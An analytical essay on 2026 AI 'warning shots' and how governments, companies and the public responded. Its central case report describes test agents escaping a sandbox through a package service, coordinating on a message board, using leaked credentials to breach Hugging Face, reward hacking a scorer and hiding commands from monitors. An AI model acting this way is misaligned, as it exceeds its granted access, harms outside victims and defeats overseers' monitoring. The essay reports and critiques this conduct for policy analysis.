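In December 2026, two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and a similar reaction followed. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk, although there was again no victim. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice was to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

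These reactions cast doubt on the assumption that officials need to see serious harm before they act. A convincing demonstration may prompt more action than serious harm does, provided it shows a threat to the officials' own country and someone they trust vouches for it.

### The reply that defenders need the same models

In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic argues that models that people can misuse on this scale are still worth developing and releasing, because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the attack, and the company urges other security teams to experiment with AI. Project Glasswing is based on the same idea and is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

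There is good evidence for part of this. Martin reports that Horne observed large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixing more than a thousand in a month. These flaws would exist even if nobody trained another model. Attackers also already have capable open models and tools such as ARTEX, and a halt on new development would not take these away.

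Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defences are too immature to rely on. One plausible reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. JadePuffer's agent lost the encryption key and cost its operator a possible ransom, but a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong hospital system causes the outage it was meant to prevent. If ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, most victims could have defended themselves without a frontier model.

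Under this argument, each new attack is still a reason to deploy more AI. The FBI's December warning led it to recommend more automation, though not necessarily AI. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. Companies that sell models or security products have an interest in this response, and they also publish much of the evidence about the attacks. They may be sincere, but few are likely to recommend slower AI development.

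The argument is a weak objection to licensing. It concerns who should have access to a model, and Project Glasswing showed that a developer can supply defenders without releasing a model to everyone, an arrangement a licensing agency could require. The argument is a stronger objection to a national halt, because a country that stopped while its rivals continued might have to defend itself against newer models with older ones. An international halt would avoid that problem only if governments could detect cheating.

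## Case reports: AI agents that broke out of tests

A person started each of the cyberattacks described above. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had picked it as a target. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. This is the strongest candidate for a warning shot up to December 2026, because there was no malicious user or outside attacker to blame.

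### The test and the escape

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking (OpenAI, 2026). It relied on a sandbox to contain them, a set of isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal package service that had its own internet connection.

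A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version available to the public. The sequence below comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

- *May 12*: During a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day, and the service became a message board.
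- *May 26*: Agents used the service to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access.
- *June 27*: A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- *July 4–7*: Heavy agent activity crashed the service. OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, traced the problem to its agents and closed the gaps it knew about. It then resumed the tests.
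- *July 8*: Agents found a new way to leave messages and got back onto the internet.
- *July 10–13*: Agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. With these and some previously unknown software flaws, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.
- *July 16*: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It did not know which model was responsible.
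- *July 17*: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- *July 19–20*: An alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. They found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced.
- *July 21*: OpenAI publicly admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the activity on its own network. But by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its servers and alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Between July 13 and July 19, the agents had also resumed attacking OpenAI and gained full administrator control of one of its research clusters.

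### What the August reports added

On August 26, three outside researchers published their findings alongside OpenAI's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

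Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program. OpenAI had thought in July that they wanted the test answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

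OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to training. Developers train agents by rewarding success, but agents sometimes earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the stored original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging both increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

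Impossible tasks made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that its goal was still to find a solution. Another objected to running code on real infrastructure and paused, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

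The harm to Hugging Face was limited. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on. The theft was much smaller than the one from the Mexican government, and the attack did not physically hurt anyone.

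OpenAI had several chances to stop it. The team that noticed the problem in May did not get the message to the leaders handling the July outage, and those leaders did not realise that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

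The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own network. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. But the two reports agree on the main events, and neither makes OpenAI look good, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. There is more uncertainty about what happened outside the period the researchers examined.

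OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world". It shut down the research model, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after smaller ones resumed. These steps delayed its research and went further than anything a government had required of it after the incident, but OpenAI could reverse them whenever it chose.

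### Escapes before and after July

Agents had escaped sandboxes before. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had broken out of one and emailed a researcher about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, so the episode shows that it was able to, but is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. In May, an internal OpenAI model got around its sandbox's restrictions and posted test results on GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI described a similar case the day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

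METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a graded list of earlier cases, excludes tests designed to draw out bad behaviour. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents, and the events after July gave good reason for that concern.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They were doing exercises that involved hacking a practice target. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it as OpenAI's had. Three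 cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but companies run so many tests that even a failure this rare will happen repeatedly.

On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that during its tests, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts. The tasks had not required either action, according to a congressional letter released by Rep. Greg Casar's office.

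Another case became public only because outsiders found it. For about two months in 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and shared advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, but OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that within days, the independent researchers who had studied the wiki found traces of what appeared to be OpenAI agents on more websites.

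OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. US law did not require OpenAI to report this one, but the European Union's AI Act may have, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report. OpenAI then promised a voluntary framework. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

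The incident with the clearest public victim was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach of a public health system is easier for voters to understand than a breach of a company that hosts AI models. But because of the three-month delay, Australians heard about it too late for anyone to act.

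### Letters, a subpoena and a hearing

US officials first responded by asking questions. On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, announced a letter to OpenAI requesting a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They did not demand any change in OpenAI's conduct. They asked why OpenAI had not noticed the attack as it happened, and raised the problem that safeguards on AI models can get in the way of people defending a network.

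Hugging Face had just run into that problem when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The victim of the incident was therefore arguing for wider access to AI, which is some evidence against the idea that such attacks will build support for a halt.

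Also on August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general took a harder line. In a joint letter, they told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). This request had no legal force. If OpenAI had complied, it could still have trained more capable models, but it would have known less about how well they could hack.

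On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena for OpenAI's documents. The subpoena was binding, but it only required OpenAI to hand over information. The attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the incident an "AI lab leak" and said that states had to protect consumers while preserving innovation and American competitiveness. Iowa's October lawsuit challenged the company's research more directly.

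On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats demanded that OpenAI release its logs, and 22 wrote to Anthropic about its three cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. OpenAI replied on August 31 without releasing the logs. Greg Casar, who had led the request, called the reply "insufficient".

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled *Rogue AI* on September 30. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had tried in 2020 to define a warning shot.

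According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley treated agents as products whose makers should pay if they build them recklessly, and said he would introduce a bill to that effect. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that criminal hacking laws might not work well because prosecutors often have to prove intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if the developer was careful. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted mandatory evaluations while companies develop a model and use it internally. Such evaluations would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face attack, whereas a test required only before public release would not have.

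Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China. Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." The Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards. All of them had heard about the same incident, but many kept their party's existing priorities.

### Warning shot or containment failure

Theo Bearman, a former British official who worked on AI regulation, called the attack a "quintessential warning shot" within a day or so of OpenAI's admission. Common Dreams also quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who stressed that no malicious person had used the AI: "The AI itself was the attacker." Both wanted governments to pay attention to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

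Others saw a badly run test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the word "rogue". She blamed a faulty reward function in a system that was pursuing a task its developers had given it. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." Cools argued that describing the attack as the AI's own act takes some of the pressure off OpenAI.

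Several facts support this second reading. OpenAI had prompted the models to hack and removed their filters, then placed them in a sandbox with an indirect route to the internet. Its staff let a test continue after seeing the message board. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic's three cases also fit, since the environment should never have been online. A company could correct all these mistakes without slowing AI development.

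But the agents' behavior was misalignment in the ordinary sense, and the fact that the test involved hacking only partly explains it. The message board began in training runs, and the first agents to cause trouble were not working on hacking tasks. One had to complete a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database. When they could not reach the files, they probed OpenAI's systems or asked other agents for help. The prompt to hack also did not name Hugging Face, and some agents had noted that attacking it was outside their task.

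The agents' behaviour was less alarming than that in most takeover scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan in July that the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way and had shown no sign of scheming. The August reports weaken his claim about scheming. Agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive people. There is also no evidence that they sought power for its own sake or planned to survive the end of the test. But the same techniques could mislead a human investigator who relied on the transcripts.

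The two readings are compatible, since weak containment let the agents out and misalignment led them to attack a company once they were out. People disagree mostly about the remedy. If the sandbox was the main problem, companies can fix it themselves, but if it was the models' behaviour, better sandboxes will help only until the models learn to defeat them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a group opposed to the AI race, told Nolan that people keep postponing the question of regulation, even though smarter AI will make the next incident different.

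If escapes become rare after companies tighten their sandboxes and switch on their monitoring, that would support the containment reading. The 19 cases OpenAI has listed can't yet provide that evidence, because most happened before the company made those changes.

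## Case reports: public warnings by experts and company insiders

The Hugging Face attack led US officials to write letters, issue a subpoena and hold a hearing. Some people have tried to persuade governments through public warnings alone. In October 2025, famous scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, with little visible effect. After a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action within days.

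### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

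The signatories had little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). An early report by the campaign group Turning Point USA put the number above 29,000, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later gave more than 50,000. The statement's website has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

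Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition would still halt development of superintelligence until scientists reached a consensus. The statement also does not specify who judges whether there is a consensus, how to measure public support, or at what point ordinary AI research becomes development of superintelligence. A legislator would need these details to draft a bill.

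The statement's more modest aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, which is what a fire alarm does in the EA Forum's sense. It may have partly succeeded, and a poll released with it suggested that most Americans agreed. But no government adopted the prohibition. The closest official step came almost eleven months later, when Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and by then there were several more immediate reasons to propose one.

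### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were talking openly about slowing down. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

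On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,386. Senior signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

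The letter's signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

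This is a request for the means to slow down, with no commitment to use them, much like the off switch in the two-stage plan for a halt. The cautious wording probably made it easier for executives to sign, but gave politicians little to argue about. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, was much blunter in a personal comment, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

In early August the US government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. There is little reason to credit the letter for this, since it refers to work "already underway" on monitoring new models.

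### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On September 8 he announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

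Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon up, which made it hard to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

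The post had more than 150 million views by September 10, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that it failed to say what anyone should do. Views count how often X displayed a post, so fewer people than that read it. Even so, earlier resignation posts drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made nearly the same complaint as the new post. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in two days.

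Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They wanted very different things:

- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether".
- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he already had with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers build in a human-operated "kill switch".
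- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

Only the first of these would be a halt. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which expresses strong concern but is not a policy. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

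Some members were unmoved. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would save their staff from learning about AI, so support for a committee is a poor measure of alarm.

The House had four working days left before the election, and congressional leaders showed little urgency. A week after Coxon's post, a group of senators was working on a bipartisan bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had not published the text, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). None of the House bills looked close to passing.

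### Why this warning spread

One explanation is that people trust an insider who gives something up. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The signatories of the 2025 statement were eminent, but most had never worked on a frontier model. Being an insider may have helped Coxon, but it wasn't enough for Leike, Sharma or the more than a thousand insiders who signed the July letter.

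Another possible explanation for the alarm over Coxon's post is that the Hugging Face attack had made the danger concrete. He posted seven weeks after OpenAI's admission and 13 days after the detailed reports. He could point to agents that had already acted on their own and argue that more capable ones with "the same independent volition" could cause "extreme havoc" (WPLG, *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks*, 2026). Some politicians had also reacted to the attack before he posted. Casar demanded OpenAI's logs in August. On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to slow down together (letter released through the New York State Assembly, 2026). But these politicians already worked on AI regulation. The July letter also came much sooner after OpenAI's admission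 than Coxon's post did, yet it caused far less alarm in Congress.

The November 3 election also gave members a reason to take a public position quickly. Democrats could blame Republican leaders for doing nothing and promise to act in 2027, which fits the party imbalance among those who spoke up. The election doesn't explain the response from British politicians or the 100 million views in a couple of days, though a popular post is itself a reason for candidates to speak.

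Lichtenberg suggests two other possible explanations. One is that the public was already hostile to the industry, since opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026. The other is that the post set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whatever the evidence. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. If there was a cascade, part of the difference between Coxon and Sharma may be luck, such as which large accounts shared the post first.

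The order of events is not enough to tell these explanations apart. By September 2026 the insiders, the recent attack, the election and the hostility to data centres were all present. The 2025 statement had none of these to the same degree, and it asked for something different in a different format. I suspect the attack mattered a good deal, because it gave politicians an example to cite, but the July letter's failure to cause similar alarm suggests that the attack was not enough on its own. Coxon's plain wording may also have contributed.

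### Amodei's calls for a slowdown

The clearest evidence that the attack changed somebody's mind comes from Amodei. Early in 2026 he had supported much stronger action only if there was better evidence of danger. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

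These are the reasons Amodei himself gave, and the first alone might have been enough. He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time about controlling dangerous ones, so companies would not have known what to do with the extra time.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By that evening the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Amodei said explicitly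 that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

On November 30, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or use inside a company. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The blocking power comes close to licensing, except that a company could presumably go ahead unless the government objected. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

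### How much Anthropic's delay slows things down

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical staff onto safety projects. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

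The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect can be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues, and staff can probably use what they learn when the training run starts.

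Waiting periods do better in the group's model because they apply to every new system. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The proposed 60–90 days would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, since researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. But these measures would fall far short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

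The estimates measure lost time. The delay could also make the next model safer by giving staff six more weeks to work on it, but that benefit is harder to forecast. Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposed law but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics replied that company warnings serve the companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares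 rose about 8% in early trading when the company, by then listed, announced its training delay. Other factors may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

This objection is weak against Coxon, who gave up his shares, and stronger against executives, who can gain both from a reputation for caution and from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Even so, a motive for giving a warning doesn't make it false. Outside investigators documented what the Hugging Face agents did, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei's account of it, but his forecast about a swarm taking over the internet has no such support.

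Karpf's best argument is about enforcement. The law places supervisors inside banks, whereas evaluators invited by a company may depend on it for access and hope to work for it later. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The November proposals partly answer this by making evaluators compulsory. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Those positions are hard to explain as an attempt to escape regulation. But until a legislature adopts the proposals, Anthropic can end its 14-day wait or start its training run whenever it likes.

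## Surveys: how worried the public became

Amodei says he became more willing to slow AI development during 2026. Pollsters can track whether the public's views also changed by repeating a question in the same words, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare. The few American surveys that do this show large increases in concern in 2023 and early 2025, before agents broke into Hugging Face. The evidence for a further rise after July 2026 is mixed.

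### The questions that pollsters repeated

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). That share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since.

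The overall figure stayed flat, but opinion shifted within age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among under-30s, and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% of 1,989 adults that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36% of 1,110 at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose to 43% of 1,112 citizens in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% of 1,099 in a poll that ended on April 2, 2026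 (YouGov, 2026). Concern has therefore risen sharply since December 2024, but only back to about its April 2023 level.

The longest survey series on jobs come from the polling companies YouGov and Gallup. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

| Share of respondents (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
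|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52 (Aug) | 51 (Aug) | 50 (June) | 52 (June) |
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | – | 34 (Dec) | 40 (Mar), 47 (June) | 46 (Apr) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 (Apr), 43 (Nov) | 36 (Dec) | 37 (Mar), 43 (June) | 45 (Apr) |
| YouGov: workers concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay | 35 (July) | 35 (Mar), 34 (Aug) | 35 (June) | 36 (Apr) |
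| Gallup: workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | – | – | 20 | 27 |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. YouGov's recent polls have a margin of error of about 4 points. A change between two polls combines the error of both, so its margin is about 5.5 points (the square root of the sum of the two squared margins). The 13-point rise in negative views of AI's effect on society between December 2024 and June 2025 is far larger than that margin. The six-point rise in extinction concern between March and June 2025 only just exceeds it, and the two-point rise over the following nine months is well within it. Gallup's seven-point rise exceeds sampling error if each sample had more than about 300 workers, or perhaps 500 after allowing for weighting.

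The essay *Warning shots* said that concern had grown very fast since the start of 2026. Neither Pew's total nor YouGov's question about society supports this, at least up to June. Worry about jobs fits the claim better, since Pew found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. But answers to YouGov's question about people's own jobs hardly changed in almost three years. Workers may expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own, or the rise may have come after YouGov's April poll.

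The survey series even differ on whether attitudes improved or worsened. Gallup (2026) reports that in its surveys with Bentley University, attitudes toward AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. YouGov found that views of AI's effect on society became much more negative during part of the same period.

### Before and after July and September 2026

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the Hugging Face attack. Pew's survey ended on June 28. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults interviewed between June 16 and July 19. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Both surveys could serve as a baseline for later ones.

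The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, which found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac called this "little changed" from its poll of March 30. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. The March edition had already reported that a growing number of people expected more harm than good, so on this question the increase came before all three events.

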